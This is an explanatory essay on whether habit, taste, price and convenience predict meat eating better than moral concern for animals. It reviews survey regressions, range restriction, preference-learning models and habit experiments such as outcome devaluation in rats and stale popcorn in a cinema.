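# Habit, Taste, Price and Convenience in Meat Eating, and What They Show About People's Values

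## What it means to say that habit, taste, price and convenience drive meat eating

Researchers who study food choice often find that habit, taste, cost and convenience predict how much meat a person eats better than the person's moral attitudes to animals do. What this implies about people's values is less clear. For example, a woman who thinks that farm animals deserve better treatment might choose the chicken at her work canteen. It is at the front of the counter, it costs less than the lentil curry, she likes it, and she has had it most days this year. An observer might conclude from her lunch alone that she cares little about chickens, or from her opinions alone that the meal has nothing to do with her values.

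Her opinion is common. In the 2023 Eurobarometer, the European Union's public opinion survey, 84% of Europeans thought their country should protect the welfare of farmed animals better than it does, according to CDE Almería's *Eurobarometer* (2023), a notice from an EU information centre in Spain. Psychologists use the term "meat paradox" to describe caring about animals while eating them. *Disentangling the meat paradox* (Buttlar and Pauer, 2026) cites a representative German survey in which 66.8% of meat eaters reported feeling conflicted about it.

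### The four drivers and how researchers measure them

A habit is a learned tendency to repeat an act when a familiar cue appears, with little thought about the result. In the canteen, the cue might be the counter or the clock at half past twelve. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits*, a field study of exercise, breaks habit into repeating an act in response to a steady cue, coming to associate the cue with the act, and then performing the act automatically when the cue appears. On this account, frequency helps to form a habit but is not the habit itself, since a person can eat chicken every day and still think it over each time.

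Questionnaires differ in how closely they follow this definition. In *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, Seffen, König and Dohle (2026) measured automaticity by asking German students how far they agreed with statements such as "Eating meat is something I do automatically". On the habit scale of the Eating Motivation Survey, a standard questionnaire about why people eat particular foods, people instead tick whether they are accustomed to the food, usually eat it or find it familiar (Phan and Chambers, 2018, *Data on motivations of food choices obtained by two techniques*). Someone who loves chicken and picks it deliberately each day could tick all of these.

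Taste is the pleasure people get from a food's flavour and, in practice, from its smell and texture too. *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat*, a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines taste more narrowly as the flavour a person perceives with the tongue and mouth, and separates this from "taste" in the sense of personal preference. Surveys tend to mix the two senses. The liking scale in the Eating Motivation Survey includes both "because it tastes good" and "because I like it", but people can like a dish for reasons that have little to do with its flavour, such as who used to cook it for them.

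Price is what a food costs compared with the alternative. Economists can take it from receipts, but food-motive questionnaires measure how much people attend to it. *A Humanities-Based Explanation for the Effects of Emotional Eating and Perceived Stress* describes the Food Choice Questionnaire, a standard instrument in which people rate on a five-point scale how important it is that food is cheap or good value. A person may rate price as very important even if chicken and lentils cost the same where they shop.

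Convenience has the loosest meaning of the four. Rethink Priorities divides it into availability (whether the food is on sale where the person is, on the same menu or in the same aisle) and functionality (how much time and effort it takes to prepare, how well it keeps, how many dishes it suits). Availability depends on the surroundings, not the food. In a canteen, where staff do the cooking, convenience is mostly availability. The extreme case of availability is a default, the option a person gets unless they ask for another. The Eating Motivation Survey puts "because it is easy to prepare" on its convenience scale but "because it was what was served" on a separate scale for limited choice. A researcher who reports only the convenience score will therefore miss some of the people who ate something because it was served to them.

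A moral attitude is a person's judgement about how people should treat animals, or about whether eating them is right. The Eurobarometer survey covers treatment. Riuzzi, Contiero and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic analysis of the EU citizens' attitudes toward farmed animal welfare*, sorted its 26,376 respondents by their answers to twelve questions on topics such as living space, transport, slaughterhouses and labels. About 74% belong to groups in which more than 80% of members gave the concerned answer to at least ten of the twelve. This figure may be somewhat inflated because one question mentioned the breeding of cats and dogs alongside farmed animals, which Riuzzi and colleagues flag as a possible source of bias. More importantly, none of the twelve questions is about whether eating animals is wrong. The woman in the canteen can believe that chickens need more room and still eat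 one without contradicting herself.

Other studies measure how much animals matter to people when they choose food. *Comparing meat abstainers with avid meat eaters and committed meat reducers* includes "animal friendly" among thirteen characteristics that shoppers rate for importance, and *Rationalisation of meat consumption in New Zealand adolescents* uses a two-item animal welfare scale. These scales measure a motive for choosing food, which is likely to follow diet more closely than a general judgement about animals. The version of the Eating Motivation Survey that Phan and Chambers used covers seventeen motives but not the treatment of animals. *Polarizing Plates*, a comparison of omnivores and vegans, added three items from the Food Choice Questionnaire to a shorter version of the survey as an ethical scale. Without an addition like this, a study that relies on the survey cannot find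 that moral concern predicts anything.

Studies measure meat intake in different ways. Seffen and colleagues had students estimate each evening how many grams of meat they had eaten at each meal. *Comparing meat abstainers* counts the days per week on which a person eats meat at the main meal. Someone who halves her meat portions would lower her intake only on the first measure.

### Predictor, cause and reason

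"Taste drives meat eating" can mean three different things. Taste may be a predictor, meaning that people who care more about taste tend to eat more meat. It may be a cause, meaning that changing how meat or its alternatives taste would change how much meat people eat. Or it may be a reason, meaning that people count the taste in favour of eating meat. These claims are often true together, but one can be true without the others, as a few changes to the canteen can show.

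Suppose the staff of a workplace canteen hand chicken to everyone who does not ask for something else. This default causes the workforce to eat more chicken than it would if the default were lentils. But because everyone faces the same default, it cannot help predict who eats more chicken than whom. Hardly anyone would give it as a reason for eating chicken, either.

Price can be one of a person's reasons for eating meat without affecting or predicting what they eat. The woman sincerely counts the low price in the chicken's favour, but when the canteen raises it to the price of the curry, she buys the chicken as often as before, because she likes it enough to choose it for taste alone. If colleagues who mention price also eat no more chicken than colleagues who don't, then mentioning price doesn't predict how much chicken people eat.

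A habit score can predict meat eating without measuring a cause of it or a reason for it. Suppose the staff fill in a habit questionnaire that asks how often they have the chicken. High scorers will eat more chicken, since that is nearly what the question asked. This problem arises in actual research. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits* points out that the widely used Self-Report Habit Index mixes frequency and self-identity with automaticity. Such a score could predict intake even if no cue triggered anything and nobody had ever taken the chicken because they usually do.

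Surveys of food motives record the reasons people give, and Rethink Priorities objects to treating them as evidence about causes, because the factors people perceive as important may differ from the factors that would get them to change their diets. The objection applies to the best-known figures, such as those in the International Food Information Council's *For The First Time In 21 Years, Convenience Outranks Health* (2026), where 88% of US adults cited taste and 78% cited price. People who feel uneasy about eating meat also have a motive to find good reasons for it. According to *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, meat eaters justify the practice as "nice", "necessary", "normal" and "natural". "Nice" is close to taste and "normal" is close to habit, so a person who cites taste or habit may be defending a meal she chose for other reasons.

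The word "driver" is clearest when used only for causes. A driver is anything that changes how much meat a person eats, whether or not the person counts it as a reason.

### Reading preferences from choices

Economists use the revealed preference approach to infer people's preferences from their choices, without a questionnaire. If a diner is offered two dishes and takes the chicken, they infer that she preferred the chicken. A preference learner is a statistical model or AI system that makes this kind of inference from many observed choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of social networking sites, which use people's past behaviour to select the stories they see.

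A learner needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. The usual one gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person wants it all things considered, and supposes that people pick the option with the higher utility more often, though not every time. In the version that Evans and colleagues use, the chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where $U$ is its utility. For a choice between a meat dish and a vegetarian dish this reduces to

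$$\ln\frac{P(\text{meat})}{P(\text{vegetarian})} = \alpha\,\bigl(U_{\text{meat}} - U_{\text{vegetarian}}\bigr)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of meat: the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. The consistency parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person acts on the difference in utility. At zero she might as well toss a coin, and as it grows very large the slightest advantage decides every choice. (Evans and colleagues call $\alpha$ a noise parameter, though a higher value means less noise.)

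Suppose the woman takes the chicken at four lunches out of five. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If $\alpha$ is 1, the chicken's utility exceeds the curry's by 1.39. If $\alpha$ is 2, the gap is only 0.69. The learner cannot tell from her lunches which value of $\alpha$ is right, because a strong preference that she follows loosely and a weak one that she follows reliably produce the same record. For any positive $\alpha$, though, the learner will infer that she prefers the dish she takes more often. The formula doesn't show why she prefers it, since flavour, price, the position on the counter and any qualms about chickens all go into the same utility.

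### Noise and bias

Noise is variation in choices that has no consistent direction. She might misread the menu on Tuesday and get the curry, then pick up the wrong plate on Thursday when she meant to have the curry. More noise means a lower $\alpha$, which moves her choices towards an even split but never past it.

Bias pushes choices one way. Suppose that she in fact wants the curry slightly more, with a gap of 0.5 in its favour and $\alpha$ at 1. Left to that preference, she would take the chicken on about 38% of days. Now add a default that raises the log-odds of chicken by 1.9, and the figure climbs to 80%. A learner that allows only for noise receives the same record as before, four lunches out of five, and again infers a preference for chicken of 1.39. More data will not help. Another year of lunches would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. (To call the default's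 push a bias is already to assume that it forms no part of what she wants. That is fairly easy to accept for the position of a dish on a counter and much harder for its flavour.)

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about the person's values. Some meat eaters are in a similar position. Seffen and colleagues recruited students who ate meat at least four times a week and wanted to eat less, and research they cite suggests that people carry out only about half of their intentions across different areas of life.

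A learner can allow for some biases if its designers write them in, as Evans and colleagues did for temptation. Their simulated diner discounts delayed rewards, so that a reward at delay $d$ counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ sets how steep the discount is. A nearby treat can therefore outweigh a better meal further away. A diner who does not foresee this sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe, passes the Donut Store on the way and goes in. In one test, the diner ended up with donuts on two of three trips. From those three trips, a learner with no allowance for temptation inferred a preference for donuts, while one that allowed for it gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. That figure rises if the learner initially assigns a low probability to heavy noise, and it depends on temptation having the form that the designers assumed.

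### Three possible verdicts

Suppose researchers establish that habit, taste, price and convenience together cause nearly all of the woman's chicken lunches. One might draw three conclusions about her values.

Her lunches may reflect her values. On this view, she cares about pleasure, money and time, and somewhat about chickens, and what she chooses at the counter shows how much each matters to her. Someone who accepts this will treat her choices as better evidence of her values than her survey answer, because she didn't have to give anything up to answer the survey.

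The lunches may instead express some of her values but not her moral ones. In that case, her choice of chicken is good evidence that she enjoys it and likes to save money, but her judgement about animals played no part, perhaps because nothing at the counter brought it to mind. A preference learner could work out from her lunches what she likes to eat, but it would need another source to learn what she thinks is right.

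Her lunches may also express no values at all. If a familiar cue or a default settled what she ate, she may have made no judgement for the lunch to express. This would be true of every lunch only if all four drivers were non-evaluative, meaning that they work without expressing a judgement about what is good or right.

The answer could differ between drivers and between eaters. It depends partly on facts that experiments can establish, such as whether she would keep taking the chicken if she no longer enjoyed it, or if the curry were at the front of the counter.

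## Comparing what predicts meat intake in surveys

The claim that habit, taste, price and convenience predict meat eating better than moral attitudes do comes mainly from surveys. Researchers ask people how much meat they eat and what they think about it, then see which answers correlate most strongly with eating more. The results vary more than the claim suggests and depend heavily on which questions researchers ask. In some samples habit or taste predicts intake much better than moral concern does, but in others moral concern predicts it about as well as taste.

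### How the comparison works

Surveys measure meat intake in different levels of detail. Hentilä, Männistö and colleagues (2023), in *Associations of food motives with red meat and legume consumption*, gave Finnish adults a questionnaire on 132 foods and converted the answers into grams of red meat per day. Northrope, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany*, asked people how many days a week they ate red meat, poultry and fish. Hajer, Borghuis and colleagues (2026), in *Farm Animal Welfare on the Mind and Meat in the Diet*, asked Dutch adults only which kind of diet they followed, so someone who eats a slice of ham each day and someone who eats steak twice a day both count as omnivores.

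The researcher then picks questions about habit, liking, cost, convenience and moral attitude, and ideally fits all the answers together in one regression:

$$z_{\text{meat}} = \beta_1 z_{\text{habit}} + \beta_2 z_{\text{liking}} + \beta_3 z_{\text{cost}} + \beta_4 z_{\text{convenience}} + \beta_5 z_{\text{moral}} + \varepsilon$$

Each $z$ is a person's answer in standard deviations above or below the sample average, which makes scales with different units comparable. Each $\beta$ is a standardised coefficient, the expected difference in meat eating, also in standard deviations, between two people who are one standard deviation apart on that predictor and equal on all the others. The error term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation in meat eating that the predictors don't account for. To rank the predictors, the researcher compares the sizes of the coefficients and ignores their signs, since liking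 should go with eating more meat and moral concern with eating less.

In Northrope and colleagues' Australian sample, liking the taste of meat had a coefficient of 0.35 for red meat eating, and empathy with farmed animals had a coefficient of −0.16. Red meat eating had a standard deviation of about a day and a half per week, so people who liked the taste one standard deviation more ate red meat roughly half a day more per week. People with one standard deviation more empathy ate it about a quarter of a day less.

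### The theory of planned behaviour

Many of these surveys build on the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people mostly do what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the approval they expect from people who matter to them (the subjective norm), and how easy they think the act would be (perceived behavioural control). The woman in the canteen might think that eating less chicken would be good and expect her friends to approve, yet not firmly intend to do it because she doubts she could find a filling lunch. Perceived control can also affect behaviour directly, because people sometimes fail to do what they intend.

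Researchers who use the theory fit two regressions, one for intention and one for behaviour. Across many kinds of behaviour, the theory typically accounts for about 39% of the variance (a measure of how much people differ) in intentions and about 27% of the variance in what people do.

"Attitude" here covers more than moral attitudes. Someone may favour eating less meat for her health or to save money, so a strong coefficient for attitude is weak evidence of concern for animals. The theory also doesn't include habit. Researchers who want to study habit or moral beliefs have to add them.

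### Where habit and taste come out ahead

In *Individual motivations for limiting meat consumption*, Zur and Klöckner (2014) gave a paper questionnaire to 210 adults in Trondheim, Norway. They combined the theory of planned behaviour with theories of how people come to feel morally obliged to act and how they respond to threats such as illness. Meat-eating habits strongly predicted how much meat people said they ate, while an intention to cut down predicted eating less. Moral beliefs, attitudes and health beliefs in turn predicted that intention. Zur and Klöckner used a convenience sample and describe some of their measures as mediocre. Unreliable questions usually make a predictor look weaker than it is, so habit may have predicted intake well partly because its questions were more reliable than others.

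Rees and Bamberg (2018) found a similar split. In two surveys that followed 227 and 212 people over time, attitudes and the perceived ease of cutting down explained about 60% of the variance in intentions to eat less meat, but habit strength was the strongest correlate of reported meat intake. They then tested implementation intentions, plans of the form "if I am in this situation, I will do that", in an experiment with 192 people, and concluded that such plans can help people carry out an aim to eat less meat. This fits the idea that familiar cues trigger meat eating, since the plan links a new response to the cue. It is also consistent with people having forgotten what they meant to do.

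The best support for taste, price and convenience together comes from Appleton (2016), *Barriers to and Facilitators of the Consumption of Animal-Based Protein-Rich Foods*, a survey meant to find ways of getting older people to eat more protein. Appleton posted questionnaires to 1,000 people in the UK aged 65 or over and received 351 usable replies. The questionnaire had two statements on each of nineteen themes that had come up in focus groups. People ate meat more often if they liked it, found it convenient and felt able to afford it, and these three had coefficients of similar size. Thinking that meat is healthy mattered about as much. The habit statements showed no clear relationship with intake. All the predictors together, including age and living arrangements, accounted for 21% of the variance, or 14% after adjusting for the number of predictors.

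None of the nineteen themes was about the treatment of animals. The closest, where food comes from, had no clear link to meat eating. Appleton's results therefore support the importance of taste, price and convenience, but not the claim that these matter more than moral attitudes.

Northrope and colleagues compared taste with moral feelings in a September 2022 online survey of 399 Australians and 399 Germans. Participants rated how important taste and other reasons for eating meat were to them, then looked at photographs of processed chicken, pork and beef and said whether they felt sorry for the slaughtered animal. In both countries, the coefficient for taste was about twice as large as the one for empathy in predicting how often people ate red meat. The two were about equal for poultry, and neither predicted how often people ate fish.

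### Where they do not

In a British survey, 737 meat eaters answered questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, and 468 of them reported four weeks later how often they had cut back on meat. Attitude to eating less meat was the strongest predictor of intention to cut back, with a coefficient of 0.52, and intention was the strongest predictor of cutting back. How often people had bought meat in the past added a little predictive power, but whether they bought it automatically added none.

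This is weaker evidence against habit than it first appears, because the outcome was cutting back, and someone who eats meat automatically every day can still cut back from a high level. Earlier research in Italy, which looked at how much meat people ate, found that habit predicted intake better than the theory's own variables did. The British data are also odd in that every measure correlated positively with every other, including the habit score with the intention to eat less meat. If the habit question was about buying meat, then more habitual buyers had stronger intentions to eat less of it. It seems more likely that many participants took the question to be about buying less. Their average answer on past buying was 2.87 on a seven-point scale from "never" to "all the time", which is low for people who all eat meat.

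The Finnish survey is larger and raises a different problem for the ranking. Hentilä and colleagues asked 3,079 adults, with an average age of 60, how important ten motives were to them when choosing food. People who cared more about sensory appeal ate more red meat, while those with more ethical concern ate less, and the two coefficients were nearly the same size (0.106 and −0.088). Someone one standard deviation above average on sensory appeal ate 8% to 9% more red meat, and someone equally far above average on ethical concern ate about 7% less. Ethical concern had a larger coefficient than cheapness or convenience.

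Hentilä and colleagues fitted each motive in a separate regression, so the coefficients are not adjusted for the other motives. They also divided each person's rating of a motive by that person's average across all 28 items. If someone rates taste more highly, her average goes up and her score for ethical concern goes down, even though she cares about ethics as much as before. Each motive's coefficient may therefore include some of the effect of the other motives.

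The table below gives the coefficients from the three studies that report them. An asterisk marks a coefficient that the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and a dash marks a driver or attitude that they did not measure as such.

| Predictor | Appleton, all meat | Northrope and colleagues, red meat (Australia / Germany) | Northrope and colleagues, poultry (Australia / Germany) | Hentilä and colleagues, red meat |
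|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | −0.09* | – | – | – |
| Taste | 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Price | 0.13 | – | – | 0.06 |
| Convenience | 0.15 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Moral concern | – | −0.16 / −0.11* | −0.20 / −0.16 | −0.09 |

The familiar ranking, which places habit, taste, price and convenience above moral attitudes as predictors of meat intake, combines studies that each tested only part of it. For example, Zur and Klöckner compared habit with moral beliefs but did not report separate results for taste, price or convenience.

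Hajer and colleagues did not measure habit, taste, price or convenience, but their results show that moral concern is not always a weak predictor. They surveyed 2,116 Dutch adults in December 2024 and scored their concern for farm animals from 1 to 4. Vegetarians and vegans averaged 3.52, people who go without meat at least one day a week averaged 3.24, and omnivores averaged 2.77. Diet group accounted for 19% of the variance in concern (eta squared = 0.19). This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.44.

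Yet about 37% of the Dutch population are omnivores with moderate or strong concern, which is roughly two in every three omnivores. Hajer and colleagues count any score above 2.50 as at least moderate concern, so the average omnivore qualifies despite being less concerned than the average vegetarian. Moral concern can therefore help to predict who eats meat even though most people who eat it are concerned. However, the concern score may partly reflect diet, because a fifth of it came from a statement that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, which vegetarians have an obvious reason to agree with and omnivores have a reason not to.

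### Habit scores that count past meals

Some habit scores largely repeat the measure of intake, like the canteen questionnaire that asked staff how often they had the chicken. *Predictors of Eating Less Meat and More Plant-Based Food* (Jeżewska-Zychowicz, Sajdakowska and colleagues, 2024) measured "habitual" meat eating among 1,003 Polish meat eaters by asking how often they had eaten meat in the past three months. The study avoided this problem by using the answers to predict whether people intended to eat less meat. But it would be unfair to compare the same score with taste or moral concern as a predictor of current intake.

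The Self-Report Habit Index, which mixes frequency, self-identity and automaticity, has a milder form of the same problem. In the British survey, habit scores and past buying correlated at 0.72. As a rough illustration, suppose that meat intake in one month correlates at 0.80 with intake in the next, and that automaticity has no influence. If habit scores were related to next month's intake only because they reflect past intake, they would still correlate with it at about 0.58 (0.72 × 0.80), which is higher than any correlation between taste and meat intake that Northrope and colleagues found.

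Including past meat intake as a predictor can also hide the influence of moral attitudes. Suppose a man gave up beef at twenty because he felt sorry for cattle, and has eaten little meat since. His past intake predicts his present intake very well. A regression that includes both his past intake and his moral attitude will attribute nearly all of the effect to past intake, even though his moral attitude is why he ate less meat.

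Researchers can reduce the overlap by using only the statements about automaticity, as Seffen and colleagues did, but habit may then no longer be the strongest predictor. In the British survey, automaticity did not improve the prediction once the researchers included past buying, though that result is hard to use because it is unclear how participants understood the question. A better test would be an experiment on whether people keep eating a food after they stop wanting it.

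### Broad attitudes against specific ones

Attitudes predict a behavior best when they are about that specific behavior. Liking the taste of meat is an attitude toward eating meat. A belief about animals' moral standing also applies to zoos, leather and medical research, so we would expect it to predict meat eating less well, even among people who take that belief seriously.

Northrope and colleagues' survey measured speciesism, the view that humans matter more than other animals simply because of their species, using statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". In Australia, speciesism correlated at 0.32 with red meat eating, but its coefficient in the full regression was only 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A reader might conclude that beliefs about the moral status of animals make no difference to diet.

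Most of the drop comes from putting speciesism next to a more specific moral measure. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of the first is

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_2\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the predictors' correlations with intake and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. Empathy for the slaughtered animal correlated at −0.40 with red meat eating and at −0.57 with speciesism. Putting these in gives (0.32 − 0.228) / (1 − 0.325), or about 0.14. So empathy alone takes away more than half of speciesism's apparent effect, before taste or anything else enters the regression. Speciesism may still matter. People who think that animals count for less may feel less sorry for them and eat more meat for that reason, in which case the regression credits empathy with an effect that began with a moral belief.

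Northrope and colleagues measured taste by asking people how important enjoyment was as a reason for eating meat, which is the justification "nice". If uneasy meat eaters rate enjoyment highly to defend what they eat, the link between taste and intake partly reflects the effect of eating meat on the reasons people give for it. Empathy is open to the same doubt, since people who eat a lot of meat may learn not to feel sorry for the animal. Northrope and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot tell which came first.

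### Moral attitudes that work through intentions

In Zur and Klöckner's results, moral beliefs predict the intention to eat less meat, and that intention predicts eating less. If moral beliefs affect intake only through intention, they make no further difference among people with the same intention, so a regression that includes both gives moral beliefs a coefficient of zero even though they affect intake. For example, if a rise of one standard deviation in moral belief raises intention by 0.5 standard deviations, and a rise of one standard deviation in intention lowers intake by 0.3, the total effect of moral belief is 0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15. This is about as large as the effect of liking in Appleton's survey, but in the opposite direction.

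Moral feelings do predict intentions well. Northrope and colleagues found that empathy predicted the intention to eat less meat in both Australia and Germany, with a coefficient of 0.27 in each. The coefficient for taste was −0.14 in Australia and −0.04 in Germany, where it was not distinguishable from zero. Among the Polish meat eaters, those who scored higher on a scale of negative feelings about meat, including being reminded of the death and suffering of animals, had roughly twice the odds of planning to eat less. In *Association of Meat Attachment with Intention to Reduce Meat Consumption*, a study of young adults, those who felt more dependent on meat had a weaker intention to cut down (−0.275), but enjoyment of meat had no clear relationship with that intention.

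Surveys tend to find that moral feelings are among the strongest predictors of people's intentions to eat less meat, while taste or habit is among the strongest predictors of how much they eat. Self-presentation may explain some of this difference. Northrope and colleagues point out that people may try to look good by saying they intend to eat less meat, and those who express the most sympathy for animals may be especially likely to do so.

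Sincere intentions often fail too. In a five-week randomised experiment, people's intention to eat less meat predicted how much they cut down if they had imagined the obstacles and made if-then plans for dealing with them, but not in the control group, which received only information. *Paths that lead astray* examines when intentions fail, using 2,777 meals eaten by people who wanted to reduce their meat intake. They were most likely to go against their intentions in restaurants and cafés, at the homes of friends and family, when others at the table were eating meat, and at meals where craving and taste were important to them. Non-routine meals also carried a risk, which is some evidence against the idea that habit is the main reason people don't eat as they intend.

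Moral concern might also reduce meat intake by making meat less appealing. Northrope and colleagues found that people with more empathy for farmed animals gave less weight to the taste of meat (the correlation was −0.43 in Australia and −0.53 in Germany). They also cite experiments in which reminding people that meat comes from an animal made them expect to like it less. If concern does make meat less appealing, some of its effect will be attributed to taste in a regression that includes taste.

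### Rated importance and actual influence

Some of the most widely quoted rankings don't measure intake. According to the International Food Information Council, Americans put taste first in its annual survey for twenty years, followed by price, healthfulness, convenience and environmental sustainability. In 2026 convenience (61%) overtook healthfulness (56%), while sustainability stayed last at 30%. The treatment of animals was not one of the five factors offered.

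The answers also vary with the question. Purdue University's *Consumers choose differently when grocery shopping online* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 US consumers in which only 37% selected taste as important when shopping for groceries online. The two surveys differ in wording as well as setting, so the gap between 88% and 37% doesn't measure how much less taste matters online. It does suggest that a percentage for the importance of taste means little without knowing what question was asked.

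We can check Rethink Priorities' objection to such ratings against the Finnish survey, because Hentilä and colleagues measured both ratings and intake. Value for money was among the highest-rated motives, but its coefficient for red meat was just 0.035. Ethical concern was among the three lowest-rated motives but had the second-largest coefficient of the ten. Nearly everyone wants good value and can find it in either meat or beans, while the few people who rate ethics highly eat noticeably less red meat.

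### Concern that nearly everyone shares

A predictor can only explain differences between people if people differ on it. Concern for farm animals is so common in Europe that this seriously limits what it can explain. Hajer and colleagues describe Dutch attitudes as relatively homogeneous, with an average of 2.99 on their four-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.63.

Statisticians call the resulting problem range restriction. Suppose that in a population with widely varying views, concern for animals correlates with meat intake at 0.50 in size. Concern then accounts for 0.50², or 25%, of the variance in intake, and other things account for the remaining 75%. Now take a second population in which the spread of concern is half as large but a given difference in concern still makes the same difference to diet. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the contribution of concern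 falls to a quarter of its former size, from 0.25 to 0.0625. The contribution of everything else stays at 0.75. Concern now accounts for 0.0625 out of 0.8125, or about 7.7% of the variance, and the square root of this gives a correlation of 0.28. In general,

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the more varied population and $u$ is the standard deviation in the narrower population divided by the standard deviation in the wider one. A researcher who compared the two correlations would think that concern mattered much less in the second population, although its effect on each person's diet was the same.

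How much this applies to real surveys depends on what we compare them with. Dutch answers have a standard deviation of 0.63. If they were spread evenly from 1 to 4, it would be 0.87, and a correlation of 0.50 in that evenly spread population would shrink to about 0.39 in the actual one. This reduction is noticeable, but too small to make a strong predictor negligible.

Researchers can also narrow the range by leaving out people who eat no meat, as the British and Polish surveys did. Moral concern has probably had its largest effect on these people. If we keep only the omnivores and part-time meat eaters from Hajer and colleagues' survey, and assume that concern varies about as much within each group, eta squared falls from 0.19 to roughly 0.13. Excluding vegetarians makes sense in a study of how to get meat eaters to cut down, but less sense in a study of whether moral attitudes affect diet,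 because it removes many of the cases in which they did.

Range restriction also affects the other drivers. Most people like meat, which limits how well liking it can predict who eats more. Shoppers in the same town face much the same prices, so price could barely predict meat intake in a survey there, even if doubling the price of chicken would halve sales. Correcting for range restriction therefore doesn't necessarily make moral concern a stronger predictor relative to the other drivers.

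Comparing predictors in a survey also doesn't show whether a widely shared concern affects how much meat people eat. If nearly everyone in a country cares about farm animals to the same degree, that concern might have lowered everyone's meat eating by a fifth or not at all, and the differences between people would look the same either way. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare populations that differ in their concern, or change how concerned people are and see whether they eat less meat.

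## Testing whether habit is at work

If habit keeps someone eating meat, she should go on eating it for a while after she stops wanting it. Researchers can't easily test this with surveys, because people who eat a lot of meat usually like it too. It is easier to test with experiments, in which researchers make the result of an often-repeated act less attractive and see whether the act continues. Rats often continue, but the results in people are mixed.

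### How a habit forms

People usually begin to repeat an act because they want its result, and the repetition gradually links the act to a cue (Carden and Wood, 2018). The woman in the canteen might first have taken the chicken because it looked good. After enough lunches, seeing the counter makes her think of taking the chicken before she has considered what she would like.

*The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with habitual runners that supports this account. Researchers flashed words for the places where the runners trained, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly for them to notice. These words made running come to mind more easily, but words for their goals in running did not.

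Habits are slow to form and slow to fade. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, argue that habits barely change when a person's goals change or when the person occasionally acts differently.

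### Outcome devaluation

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test for habit with rats in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, but watching it press doesn't show why. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, which psychologists call goal-directed behavior, or the lever may simply trigger pressing out of habit.

To find out, researchers train the rat, then make the pellets unattractive while it is away from the lever. They either let it eat pellets until it is full or, after it eats some, give it lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. They then return it to the lever and count how often it presses, without delivering any pellets. If pellets arrived, the rat could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would weaken. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less only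 if it connects pressing with pellets and no longer wants them.

Rats trained moderately to press a lever for food press less once they no longer want the food, but rats trained extensively keep pressing. Researchers conclude that repetition has turned a goal-directed act into a habit.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of such experiments, points out that in many of them the act stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. Choice seems to matter, since De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that could choose between responses during training remained sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. A canteen counter also offers a choice every day, so taking the chicken may be less likely to become a habit than pressing a single lever.

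### Stale popcorn in a cinema

Neal and colleagues ran a version of the test with people. They gave each of 98 visitors to a campus cinema a box of popcorn and showed them fifteen minutes of film trailers, supposedly to study their taste in films. Each box was randomly assigned to hold popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Another 60 people ate fresh or stale popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after. They also asked people how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, and used the second answer to measure habit.

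In a second experiment, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema while holding the box by a handle, which left one hand free for eating. For some this was the hand they usually ate with, and for others it was not. Using the unfamiliar hand should interrupt a habit, because it makes people pay attention to a movement they normally make automatically.

The table shows how much more or less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale rather than fresh, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

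| Popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11* | −12* | 0* |
| Moderate | −20 | −17 | −1* | −6 |
| Strong | −10* | −23 | +9* | −13* |

In the first experiment, people with strong habits ate about 63% of their popcorn in the cinema. Neal and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much they ate when it was fresh or stale, even though they disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. In the meeting room, where nothing reminded them of eating popcorn before, people with strong habits ate much less if it was stale. We would expect this if the cinema triggered their eating.

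The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The 10-point difference for people with strong habits has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true difference could easily be as large as the one for people with moderate habits. The case for habit depends on an interaction between habit strength, setting and freshness that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Part of that interaction comes from people with weak habits, whose response to staleness shrank from 30 points in the cinema to 11 in the meeting room. Habit theory doesn't explain this. In the second experiment, people with weak habits also stopped responding to staleness when they ate with their non-dominant hand. Neal and colleagues suggest that they were already eating too little for staleness to reduce the amount further.

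The experiment also tested only whether people keep eating food they already have. The researchers handed everyone popcorn and left out those who declined it or ate none. This is closer to whether the woman in the canteen finishes her chicken than to whether she picks it.

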